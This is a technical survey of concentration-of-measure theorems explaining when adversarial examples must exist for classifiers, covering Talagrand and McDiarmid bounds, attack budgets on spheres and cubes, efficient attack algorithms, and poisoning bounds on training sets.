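# Adversarial-Example Theorems Beyond Product Distributions

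## The blow-up argument and its assumptions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The standard illustrations are images. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer neural network trained on over a million ImageNet photographs, correctly labels a certain picture of a peacock. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin computed a change to its pixels that the eye cannot detect but that made the network label the picture a scorpion. Similar changes produced the labels "Rottweiler" and "toaster".

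In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the classifier's linearity. When a model adds up weighted inputs, a tiny change to each of n coordinates, each with the right sign, shifts the total by an amount proportional to n. They changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave to a picture by moving every pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

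Another family of theorems, which began to appear in 2018, derives adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional probability rather than from properties of the classifier. They show that, for suitable distributions of inputs, any classifier that makes some errors has an error close to almost every input. The proofs use a property of the distribution called measure concentration. Distributions with independent coordinates always have this property when distance is the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so how widely these theorems apply depends on how well the property holds when coordinates depend on one another.

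### Expansion and the concentration function

A metric probability space consists of a set of inputs, a distance d between them and a probability distribution μ over them. Each input has n coordinates. For images, d is often the Euclidean distance; for strings of bits, it is usually the Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. If the coordinates are independent under μ, then μ is a product measure.

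Take any set A of inputs and a distance b. The b-expansion of A is everything within b of it:

$$A_b = \{x : d(x, A) \le b\}.$$

The concentration function records how badly expansion can go for a set that starts with at least half the probability:

$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(A_b) : \mu(A) \ge 1/2\}.$$

α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside the expansion. Measure concentration means that α(b) becomes tiny while b is still small compared with the typical distance between two inputs, so sets "blow up". Equivalently, every function with Lipschitz constant 1 stays close to its median on almost all inputs. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch distances.

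Coin flips can have the blow-up property or lack it. With 10,000 independent fair coins, the outcomes with at most 5,000 heads hold about half the probability. Expanding this set by changing up to b = 150 coordinates, or 1.5% of them, takes in every outcome with up to 5,150 heads, which is about 99.9% of the probability. If a single coin is flipped instead and its result copied into all 10,000 coordinates, the outcome "all tails" has half the probability, and expanding it adds no probability until b reaches 10,000. Each coordinate on its own is a fair coin in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dependence between coordinates.

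### The theorem and its two steps

Let h(x) be the label that the classifier gives to x and c(x) the true label. The error region E is the set of inputs where h(x) ≠ c(x), and its probability η = μ(E) is the ordinary error rate. An attacker who may move an input by at most b succeeds exactly when the input lies in E_b, the b-expansion of E. The adversarial risk is therefore μ(E_b), and the question is how fast it grows with b.

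Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a general bound in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. If α(b₁) < η and α(b₂) ≤ γ, then the adversarial risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − γ.

The proof needs two steps because the concentration function applies only to sets with probability at least one half, and a decent classifier's error region has a much lower probability.

The first step shows that E, expanded by b₁, holds more than half. Suppose it does not. Then the set S of points outside the expansion holds at least half, so the concentration function applies to S: the b₁-expansion of S misses at most α(b₁) of the probability. That is less than η, so the expansion of S cannot miss the whole of E. Some misclassified point x therefore lies within b₁ of a point y in S. But then y lies within b₁ of E, which contradicts the choice of S. (In a continuous space the nearest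 point of S may exist only as a limit, and an arbitrarily small addition to b₁ repairs this.)

In the second step, the expanded region already holds more than half the probability, so the concentration function applies directly, and expanding by a further b₂ leaves out probability at most α(b₂) ≤ γ. By the triangle inequality, every point in the resulting region lies within b₁ + b₂ of the original error region.

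The same reasoning bounds the average distance from an input to its nearest error. That average equals the integral of 1 − μ(E_z) over all distances z. Up to b₁ the integrand is at most 1 − η, and beyond b₁ it is at most α(z − b₁). The average is therefore at most

$$(1-\eta)\,b_1 + \int_0^\infty \alpha(z)\,dz.$$

The proof does not refer to a network, a training method or the number m of training samples, so more data can help only by lowering η. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep-learning theory, treats the result as a fact about measure rather than about any architecture, and judges that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Because the bound covers every error region of probability η, it caps what later authors call intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier with at least that error rate could have on the distribution.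 The result establishes only that misclassified neighbours exist, and there may be no feasible way to find them.

### Normal Lévy families and the size of the budget

To turn the theorem into numbers one needs a bound on α. The most common comes from normal Lévy families: sequences of spaces, one for each dimension n, for which

$$\alpha_n(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 n b^2}$$

with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. The definition presupposes a scale on which typical distances are about 1. Solving for the two budgets gives

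$$b_1 > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\eta)}{k_2 n}}, \qquad b_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}{k_2 n}},$$

and the total is their sum. Mahloujifar and colleagues print something smaller in part 2 of their Theorem 3.7, with both logarithms under a single square root, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) repeat the formula in the conference version of the same paper. Their proof does not support it, since it splits the budget as b₁ + b₂, and the sum of two square roots exceeds the square root of the sum.

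The printed formula is false for some normal Lévy families. One counterexample has Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1/n, for which k₁ = k₂ = 1/2 is valid, and an error region that is a half-space of probability 1%. The single-root formula gives a budget of about 3.96/√n for reaching 99% adversarial risk, but expanding the half-space by that much covers only about 95% of the probability. The required budget is about 4.65/√n, which is below the 5.59/√n given by the sum formula. The two formulas differ by at most a factor of √2 and depend on n in the same way. For product measures under Hamming distance, Talagrand's inequality does yield a single root, by a different proof.

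Papers in this area state the required budget as either 1/√n or √n, and both are correct because they measure distance on different scales. On the unit sphere, typical distances are about 1 and the budget shrinks like 1/√n. Between random bit strings, the Hamming distance is of order n and the budget grows like √n. In both cases, the required budget as a fraction of the typical distance falls like 1/√n.

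The bound depends on the error rate only through the square root of a logarithm, so high accuracy is a weak defence. With the Gaussian constants above, cutting η from 1% to 0.01% lengthens the first step by less than 50%. A classifier would need an error rate that falls exponentially in n to force the attacker to cover a fixed fraction of the typical distance as n grows.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list several normal Lévy families. These include the uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the cube, and Gaussian inputs of the kind just described, all with Euclidean distance. The list also includes every product measure under normalised Hamming distance, rotation matrices under a suitable metric, and uniformly random permutations under Hamming distance. The coordinates of a random permutation are not independent, because a value that appears in one position cannot appear in another,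 so concentration in Hamming distance does not require independence.

For particular spaces, an isoperimetric inequality gives sharper constants. Such an inequality is a lower bound on how much any set of a given probability grows when expanded. The general theorem needs only an upper bound on α, obtained by any method.

### Mistakes and changed labels

The theorem above requires h to misclassify the altered input x′, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the error-region definition and distinguish it from two others in common use. Under the label-change definition, which they call "prediction change", the attacker needs only h(x′) ≠ h(x), whatever the true labels are. Under the "corrupted instance" definition, the new prediction must differ from the true label of the original input, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x).

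A perfect classifier separates the first two definitions completely. Its error region is empty and stays empty under expansion, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget. Its label-change risk can still be close to 1. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple case. Draw points uniformly from the unit sphere in n dimensions and let the true class be the hemisphere, given by the sign of the first coordinate x₁. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so x₁² averages 1/n, and Markov's inequality gives

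$$P\left(|x_1| \ge n^{-1/4}\right) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With n = 10,000, at least 99% of the points have a first coordinate with absolute value below 0.1. Almost every point is therefore close to the equator, and a small push across it changes the perfect classifier's output. The true label changes too, so the classifier is correct both before and after the push.

The general label-change theorem, which Mahloujifar and colleagues prove in an appendix, follows from the same two steps. Suppose that no single label covers more than 1 − λ of the probability, with λ at most 1/2. One can then split the labels into two groups so that the smaller group has probability between λ/2 and 1/2. If α(b₁) < λ/2 and α(b₂) ≤ γ/2, expanding either group by b₁ + b₂ covers all but γ/2 of the probability. At least 1 − γ of the inputs therefore lie within b₁ + b₂ of both groups, so each of these has a neighbour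 with a different label. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the result for the sphere, ball and cube by noting that any partition into a few parts of non-negligible size puts most points near a part other than their own.

This version has its own exception, a classifier that gives nearly every input the same label. Diochnos and colleagues studied an example where the inputs are random bit strings and both the true rule and the learned rule have the form "all of these bits equal 1". Suppose the true rule involves 2 bits and the learned rule 100. The learned rule almost always outputs no, and changing its output takes about 50 flips on average, which looks robust. But it takes at most 3 flips to reach a mistake, because setting the two relevant bits to 1 makes the true answer yes while the classifier still outputs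 no.

The definitions coincide if the classifier is right on the original inputs and small changes never alter the true label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats both conditions as approximately met for accurate classifiers in practice, which is reasonable for photographs. But the second condition is hard to reconcile with concentration. The true labelling also divides up the inputs, so the label-change theorem applies to it too, and in a concentrated space with sizeable classes, most inputs lie near an input whose true class is different. Conversely, if two equally likely classes lie more than b apart, expanding one of them by b adds nothing to its probability, and α(b) is still 1/2. So if an imperceptible change never turns a cat into a dog, the combined distribution of cats and dogs does not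 concentrate at the distance of such a change. The error-region argument may still work on a class-conditional distribution (the distribution of inputs within one class). If pictures of cats concentrate and the classifier gets some of them wrong, most pictures of cats lie close to a misclassified one.

### What an application must supply

Applying the theorem to real data requires a distribution that concentrates, a metric in which it does so, and an error region with enough probability. Concentration depends on the metric as well as the distribution. Uniformly random bit strings concentrate in Hamming distance, but if distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, every two distinct strings are exactly 1 apart and no set grows until b reaches 1. The error region is measured by its probability under μ, so errors on inputs that the distribution never produces add nothing to η.

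For photographs, the assumption about the distribution is the hardest to establish. Diochnos and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the bounds proved up to then, including their own, did not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether image distributions concentrate to future work.

In that work, "concentrated" has two meanings. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, use it for measure concentration, and so report that highly concentrated datasets are inevitably non-robust. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call a distribution concentrated when nearly all its probability sits on a set whose volume is exponentially small in n, and they show that a robust classifier can exist only for data of this kind. Bastounis and colleagues use both senses within one survey. A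 distribution can have both properties or only the second. Data spread evenly over one tiny ball has both, while data split between two tiny balls far apart has only the second. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the clash by renaming Pal's property "localized". "Small-volume data" is a plainer name, and it also leaves "concentration" to mean the blow-up of sets.

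## Inputs with independent coordinates

For product measures under Hamming distance, concentration holds with explicit constants. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that every set S of inputs satisfies

$$\mu(S_b) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(S)}.$$

The coordinates can have different distributions, and they can be bits, real numbers or anything else. If S is the classifier's error region, with probability η, then the adversarial risk reaches 1 − γ once

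$$b \ge \sqrt{n \ln\frac{1}{\eta\gamma}}.$$

Talagrand's bound covers sets of any probability, so a single application replaces the two steps of the general theorem.

### Two proofs, and where they use independence

Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to S. Talagrand's proof uses induction on the number of coordinates to show that the average of $e^{tf(x)}$ is at most $e^{t^2 n/4}/\mu(S)$ for every t > 0. Markov's inequality with t = 2b/n then gives the bound.

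The step from n to n + 1 coordinates fixes the value ω of the new coordinate. There are two ways to move a point (x, ω) into S. If ω stays the same, x must move into the slice of S whose last coordinate is ω. Changing ω adds 1 to the distance, but x then only has to move into the projection of S, which allows any last value and is therefore at least as large as the slice. Choosing the better option for each ω and averaging over ω multiplies the bound by at most $e^{t^2/4}$. The result for n coordinates applies to both options because the coordinates are independent, so x has the same distribution whatever ω is.

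McDiarmid's inequality leads to a bound of the same order. It concerns any function f of n independent coordinates that changes by at most 1 when a single coordinate changes. If a is the average of f, then

$$\Pr[f \le a - t] \le e^{-2t^2/n},$$

and the same bound holds for the probability that f is at least a + t. The distance to S is such a function, and it equals 0 on S. Setting t = a gives η ≤ exp(−2a²/n), so the average distance to an error is at most √(n ln(1/η)/2), which is how Mahloujifar and colleagues bound it. The upper tail then shows that all but a fraction γ of inputs lie within

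$$b = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\eta}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}\right)$$

of the error region. This is never more than the budget from Talagrand's bound, and the two are equal when η = γ. Talagrand also obtained this sharper form by refining the induction.

The proof of McDiarmid's inequality reveals the coordinates one by one and tracks the expected value of f. Because the coordinates are independent, revealing one does not change the distribution of those still hidden. We can therefore compare two possible values of the revealed coordinate while holding the others fixed, and the resulting distances to S differ by at most 1. The change in the expectation at each step thus lies within a range of width 1. The n changes largely cancel, so the total fluctuation is of order √n.

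This step fails when a single coin flip is copied into 10,000 coordinates. Revealing the first coordinate determines all the others, so the expected distance to "all tails" changes from 5,000 to either 0 or 10,000. If McDiarmid's inequality applied, the expected distance before the reveal would be at most 59.

### The budget for image-sized inputs

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs and an attacker wants to succeed on 99%. Then ln(1/(ηγ)) is about 9.21 and the budget is about 3.03√n. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, so the budget is about 85 coordinates, or 11% of the total. A colour photograph at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 coordinates, so the budget is about 1,180, or 0.8%.

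These percentages would apply to images with independent pixels, which look like static. Hamming distance also doesn't measure the size of each change, so turning a pixel from black to white adds as much distance as brightening it slightly. Someone looking at a digit with 85 arbitrarily altered pixels could well notice the changes.

For uniformly random bits, Diochnos and colleagues found how much of this budget is necessary. They used a known isoperimetric inequality, by which the sets that expand least are Hamming balls, each containing the strings within some distance of a fixed string. The number of bits in which a random string differs from the fixed one is approximately normal when n is large, and the required budget becomes

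$$b \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma) - \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 2.33√n flips, or 65 of 784 and roughly 900 of 150,528. No bound that covers all product measures can be lower than this, so Talagrand's overshoots the best possible one by at most about 30%.

Fair coins are probably the worst case for the attacker, as Talagrand suggested. If each bit equals 1 with probability p, Talagrand's bound for biased bits multiplies the budget by about 2√(p(1 − p)) when n is large. For pixels that are white 10% of the time, the attacker needs about 60% of the general budget.

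### Other ways to measure distance

Independence does not guarantee concentration in other metrics. The ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate, is often used to limit changes to images. For example, a classifier on inputs uniform in the solid cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, might err exactly when the first coordinate is below 0.01. An ℓ∞ budget of b then raises the risk only from 1% to 1% plus b, regardless of the number of coordinates. Reaching 99% therefore requires b = 0.98, almost the full width of the cube.

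How quickly a region grows in ℓ∞ distance depends on its shape, and other regions in the same cube grow very quickly. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, compared two labelling rules. If the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, an ℓ∞ change of b can flip it for a fraction 2b of inputs. If it depends on whether the sum of the coordinates exceeds n/2, the fraction is at least 1 − 1/(4nb²). With 784 coordinates and b = 0.1, the fractions are 20% and at least 96.8%.

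The solid cube does concentrate in Euclidean distance. Ding and colleagues cite the classical result that a set A with at least half the probability satisfies

$$\mu(A_b) \ge \Phi\left(b\sqrt{2\pi} + \Phi^{-1}(\mu(A))\right).$$

The bound does not depend on n, so together with the two-step proof it shows that a budget of about 1.9 is enough to go from 1% error to 99% risk in any dimension. Typical distances between inputs grow like √n, from about 11 for 784 coordinates to about 158 for 150,528, so the budget becomes a small fraction of them.

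When the data points are corners of the cube, every coordinate is 0 or 1 and the coordinates are still independent, but no ℓ∞ change below 1 reaches another data point. A classifier that rounds each coordinate to 0 or 1 gives the same answer after any ℓ∞ change below 1/2. Euclidean distance between corners is the square root of Hamming distance, so a budget of order √n flips corresponds to a Euclidean distance of order n^(1/4). The 65 flips needed for 784 random bits correspond to a Euclidean distance of 8.1, and the 900 flips needed for 150,528 bits correspond to about 30.

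Ding and colleagues obtained a robust classifier for real images by rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, which moves each image to a corner of the cube. Their network had 97.65% accuracy on the rounded test images, and a certification method gave an upper bound of 3.00% on its error under bounded ℓ∞ attacks. On ordinary MNIST, the same method gave a bound of 37.70%. The rounded digits do not follow a product distribution, but as with random bits, the gap between data points makes small ℓ∞ changes harmless.

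Euclidean concentration can fail when coordinates have heavy tails, meaning they take extreme values fairly often. Suppose each coordinate is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t. When n is large, the inputs whose largest coordinate is below 1.44n hold about half the probability. The largest coordinate is above 99.5n in 1% of inputs, so expanding this set by Euclidean distance b cannot cover 99% of the probability until b reaches about 98n. For comparison, two random inputs are typically about 3.7n apart. But in Hamming distance, changing at most three coordinates brings more than 99% of inputs into the set.

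Talagrand gave a version of the bound in which the penalty for changing a coordinate depends on its old and new values. The exponential of that penalty must have a finite average when the two values are independent draws of the coordinate. Heavy-tailed coordinates fail this condition when the penalty is the size of the change.

### Convex error regions

Talagrand proved a stronger Euclidean result for convex sets. When probabilists speak of "Talagrand's concentration inequality", they commonly mean the theorem behind this result rather than the Hamming bound above, as *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) does. Each coordinate must lie between 0 and 1 but can have any distribution on that range, including a fair coin flip. If S is convex, the probability of being more than b away from it in Euclidean distance is at most

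$$\frac{e^{-b^2/4}}{\mu(S)}.$$

Going from 1% error to 99% risk then takes a Euclidean budget of at most 6.1, whatever the dimension.

The proof replaces Hamming distance with a "convex distance". Each point y in S has a vector with a 1 in every coordinate where y differs from the input x and a 0 elsewhere. The Hamming distance from x to S is the smallest number of 1s in any of these vectors. The convex distance is the smallest Euclidean length of any weighted average of them. *Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) relates this length to weighted Hamming distances, which give different coordinates different weights. Averaging helps when x differs from some points of S in one group of coordinates and from other points in another group, since it spreads the difference across both groups in smaller amounts. If S is convex, the same weighted average of the points y also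 lies in S, and its Euclidean distance from x is at most the length of the averaged vector because no coordinate can differ by more than 1.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier of random black-and-white images errs when the total brightness is below a cutoff, including on images with grey pixels. The error region is then convex. With 784 pixels, an attacker can move 99% of inputs into this region by dimming all the white pixels slightly, at a Euclidean distance of at most about 3.2, compared with 8.1 for flipping whole pixels. The altered images contain greys that the original distribution never produces.

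A neural network's error region need not be convex. But if both the classifier and the true rule are linear, the region consists of two convex pieces, one for each kind of mistake. At least one piece has probability η/2 or more, and applying the theorem to it raises the budget only from 6.1 to 6.3.

### Coordinates as blocks

Neither proof of the Hamming bound uses any structure within a coordinate, so a coordinate can be a large block, such as a patch of an image. The numbers within a block can depend on one another in any way, as long as the blocks are independent. But n is then the number of blocks, and replacing an entire block counts as one change.

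If N numbers form blocks of k numbers each, the attacker going from 1% to 99% may change 3.03√(N/k) blocks. That can mean altering 3.03√(kN) numbers, √k times as many as when all the numbers are independent. Treating the three colour values of each pixel as one block gives 50,176 blocks for the photograph and a budget of 680 pixels, or 1.4% of them. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels give 196 blocks and a budget of about 42 patches, more than a fifth of the picture.

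With nine or fewer blocks, the attacker's budget covers the whole input, so the theorem is trivially true. Making the blocks larger therefore cannot give a useful bound for arbitrary data. Every distribution is a product measure if the whole input is a single block, but then the attacker may replace the entire input.

### Finding the altered input

Trying every combination of 85 pixels to find the misclassified input would take far too long. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any product measure. It goes through the coordinates in order and estimates, by sampling, the chance that the input would be misclassified if the remaining coordinates were random. If some value for the current coordinate would raise that chance by at least a threshold of order 1/√n, the algorithm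 chooses it. The algorithm also replaces any value that would lower the chance by at least the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate unchanged. The unchanged coordinates move the chance only slightly up or down, while the replacements push it towards 1.

Their bound on the average number of changes is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}}.$$

The factor 1/η makes this far weaker than the existence result. For 1% error and 99% risk, it comes to about 460√n, which is more than n for both image sizes above. It falls below n only when n exceeds about 212,000.

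*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed that factor with an algorithm that reacts when the chance of misclassification changes by a given ratio, rather than by a fixed amount. With a fixed threshold, a chance that is already small can drop to zero without triggering a reaction, and the attack then fails. The new algorithm needs only a constant times √(n ln(1/(ηγ))) changes, which matches Talagrand's bound up to the constant, and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/η and 1/γ. If its estimates were exact, the paper's analysis would give twice Talagrand's budget, or about 170 of 784 coordinates and 2,350 of 150,528.

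Both algorithms must be able to draw samples from the input distribution and to check whether the classifier is wrong on any input they construct, which requires access to the true labels. Etesami and colleagues also proved that algorithms that test only points near the original input can need exponentially many tests. Suppose the error region consists of the bit strings of length n with fewer than half 1s. A typical string outside it has an excess of 1s of order √n. Flipping √n randomly chosen bits changes the number of 1s by only about n to the power 1/4, since most of the flips cancel, and this is usually too few to reach the error region. Someone who knows this region can attack it easily, so the general proof uses randomly chosen half-spaces. An efficient algorithm has to test distant points to learn which coordinates matter.

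The algorithm also works for dependent coordinates, but under a rule that does not fit photographs. After the attacker replaces one coordinate, the random process generates all later coordinates in response, and only the attacker's replacement counts as a change. This rule suits a protocol in which n parties speak in turn to produce a shared coin toss. In the copied-coin example, replacing the first flip would change all 10,000 coordinates but count as one change, whereas in a finished image it would count as 10,000.

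### Training sets as product measures

Neighbouring pixels of a photograph depend on one another because they usually show the same object. Training examples drawn at random from a large pool have no such link. Learning theorists commonly assume that examples are independent when predicting how a classifier will perform on new data. This assumption can fail, for instance when the examples are successive frames of one video, but it is much more reasonable for examples than for pixels.

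Mahloujifar and colleagues used it to prove a theorem about poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. They treated the training set as a point with m coordinates, each a labelled example. The pixels within an example can depend on each other in any way, because the whole example is one coordinate.

Consider the event that training produces a classifier that mislabels one particular test image. Suppose that this happens for a fraction q of random training sets. Talagrand's bound then lets an attacker raise its probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

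$$\sqrt{m\ln\frac{1}{q\gamma}}$$

examples. The replacements are other examples from the same distribution with correct labels. If q and γ are both 1%, the attacker needs about 740 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 1.2%. For a million images the budget is about 3,030, or 0.3%.

The event can also be that the classifier's overall error exceeds some level. If the error exceeds 5% for one training set in a hundred, the attacker can make it exceed 5% almost always. The theorem does not guarantee an error much above 5%, so it is consistent with methods from robust statistics that limit the damage from corrupted examples. It gives no guarantee when q is zero, and when q is exponentially small in m, the budget becomes a constant fraction of the training set.

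The original poisoning attack requires knowing the complete training set before replacing any example. The polynomial-time versions work online, deciding whether to replace each example without seeing the later ones. For a million examples and the same 1% and 99%, the bound from Mahloujifar and Mahmoody allows an average of about 460,000 replacements, while the idealised version of the bound from Etesami and colleagues allows about 6,100. Each test of whether a training set produces the bad event requires a complete training run, so a polynomial number of tests could still take too much computation for a large network.

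## Spheres and cubes with uneven density

The sphere concentrates about as well as a Gaussian with independent coordinates, although its coordinates are not quite independent. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the sphere to compare the errors of trained networks with the best possible arrangement of errors.

### Two concentric spheres

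In Gilmer and colleagues' classification problem, each input lies with equal probability on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere it is on. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no mistakes and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. With n = 500, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. The network made no errors on 20 million test points.

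They then searched for errors with gradient steps, projecting each step back onto the starting sphere so that the true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. They found no errors in tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, though the search could have missed some.

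Their theorem bounds the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If η is the error rate on that sphere, the bound is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\eta)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A known isoperimetric inequality shows that the error region furthest from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. When n is large, each coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of probability η starts at the height given by the formula, while most points lie close to the equator. With η = 1% and n = 500, the average distance is about 0.10, and doubling it would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. At one error in 10 million, the bound is 0.23.

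Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, using from 1,000 training points to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the bound. So the networks' errors seemed to be about as far from typical inputs as errors with that total probability can be. The gradient search may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be somewhat shorter.

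The theorem does not rule out a perfect classifier, and one of the three designs could become one. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The classifier is perfect if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1, and training on 50 million points produced such a network. After training on one million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (the paper gives the number as both 325 and 394). A typical input spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can shift the length towards coordinates where they don't offset each other. When training started from a perfect solution, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because the average loss can fall while the worst case gets worse.

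*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method for learning a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest number of training points. The method uses the distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. This result is consistent with the theorem, since a classifier that makes almost no errors can have those errors far from the data.

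Unlike a sphere, MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues considered the region containing the 1% of digits furthest along the direction of greatest variation. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59, whereas the average distance to an error of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate was 1.3. So no theorem about all classifiers can guarantee that a 1% error region on MNIST lies closer than 6.59 on average. Later studies measured the dataset's concentration by searching for such regions systematically.

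### Peak density as a multiplier

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to classes spread unevenly over the sphere or the cube. Let c be a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the space. In the theorem, an attack succeeds if the altered input no longer gets the label c, so the result covers classifiers that make no errors on the original inputs.

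The points that the classifier does not label c fill at least half of the space. Expanding this set by b leaves only a small volume δ(b) of safe points, which are labeled c and lie more than b from any point with another label. If the density of class c is at most U_c times the uniform density, the probability of any region is at most U_c times its volume. A random member of the class is therefore safe with probability at most U_c δ(b), compared with at most δ(b) if the class were uniform over the whole space.

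On the unit sphere, this gives a guarantee that a random member of the class is misclassified or open to attack with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)b^2/2}.$$

Moderate unevenness makes little difference to the attacker. With n = 784, a 99% guarantee requires b = 0.10 if the class is uniform and b = 0.21 if its peak density is a million times higher. Unevenness becomes a problem for the attacker when U_c grows exponentially with n.

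For the solid cube, the proof turns Gaussian coordinates into uniform ones by applying Φ to each. This map shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π), so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality carries over and yields

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi b^2}}{2\pi b}$$

for Euclidean distance. The theorem as printed has 2πb² in the exponent, which its own proof does not support. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out the slip, and a summary on a university website, University of Maryland's *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), has the correct exponent. The printed version is in fact false when n is large. Consider the half of the cube where the coordinates add up to at least n/2. About 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube lies more than 1.5 away from it, but the printed formula allows only 0.8 × 10⁻⁷.

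For changes to individual pixels, Shafahi and colleagues used Talagrand's inequality in the same way and obtained 1 − 2U_c exp(−b²/n), where b is now a Hamming distance.

They also discuss classifiers that may answer "don't know". Such a classifier could label only a small part of the cube and avoid wrong labels near the data. An attacker could still make the classifier less useful by pushing images into the "don't know" region, but that answer may be safer than a confident mistake.

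### Where the guarantee starts

Suppose the images of a class are uniform over a cube with sides of length 0.5, so that every pixel is independent and uses half the brightness range. With n = 784, the peak density is 2⁷⁸⁴. The Euclidean guarantee is negative until b reaches 13.1, then rises to 99% by about 13.15. (With the exponent as printed, it would become positive at 9.3.) The diameter of the full cube is 28, but two images from this class are typically only 5.7 apart. In Hamming distance, the guarantee becomes positive at 653 of the 784 pixels.

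Some of this weakness comes from comparing the class with the whole cube, but a classifier can also be quite robust here. If the smaller cube sits in the darkest corner, a rule that assigns an image to the class when its total brightness is below n/2 covers exactly half of the full cube. Almost every image in the class is about 7 from this rule's boundary, so no valid guarantee could start much below 7. If a classifier errs on 1% of the class, however, the bound for independent coordinates still puts 99% of the class's images within about 0.93 of an error. This result doesn't apply to the brightness rule, which makes practically no errors on the class.

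Photographs probably occupy far less of their cube than this. Suppose n = 3,072, as for the 32 × 32 colour images in CIFAR-10, and the class has length 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 3,052. The peak density is then 100³⁰⁵², and the formula reaches zero at b = 66.9. The cube's diameter is 55.4, so the guarantee never applies. With the misprint, it would appear to apply from b = 47, which is less than the diameter.

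Current benchmarks use much smaller budgets. The only Euclidean track of *VanillaBench* (2026) allows 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and a common Euclidean budget for ImageNet is 3.0. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring robustness over a range of budgets, because the ranking of defences changes with the budget.

A sharper form of the theorem accounts for the small fraction of the cube that a classifier assigns to each class. Even in this form, a guarantee at 0.5 for a class with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 cube requires U_c to be below about 180. If the class is uniform over a smaller cube, that cube's sides must be at least 0.998 long. For ImageNet, with n = 150,528 and a class that gets a thousandth of the cube, a guarantee at 3.0 requires sides of at least 0.9996, so images would have to look almost like uniform noise.

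Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that images may lie on a low-dimensional surface, where U_c is infinite. They replied that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the surface a positive volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. The theorem does apply to the second case above, a surface thickened this way with noise of up to 0.005 in either direction (about one grey level of an 8-bit image), but it guarantees nothing in that case.

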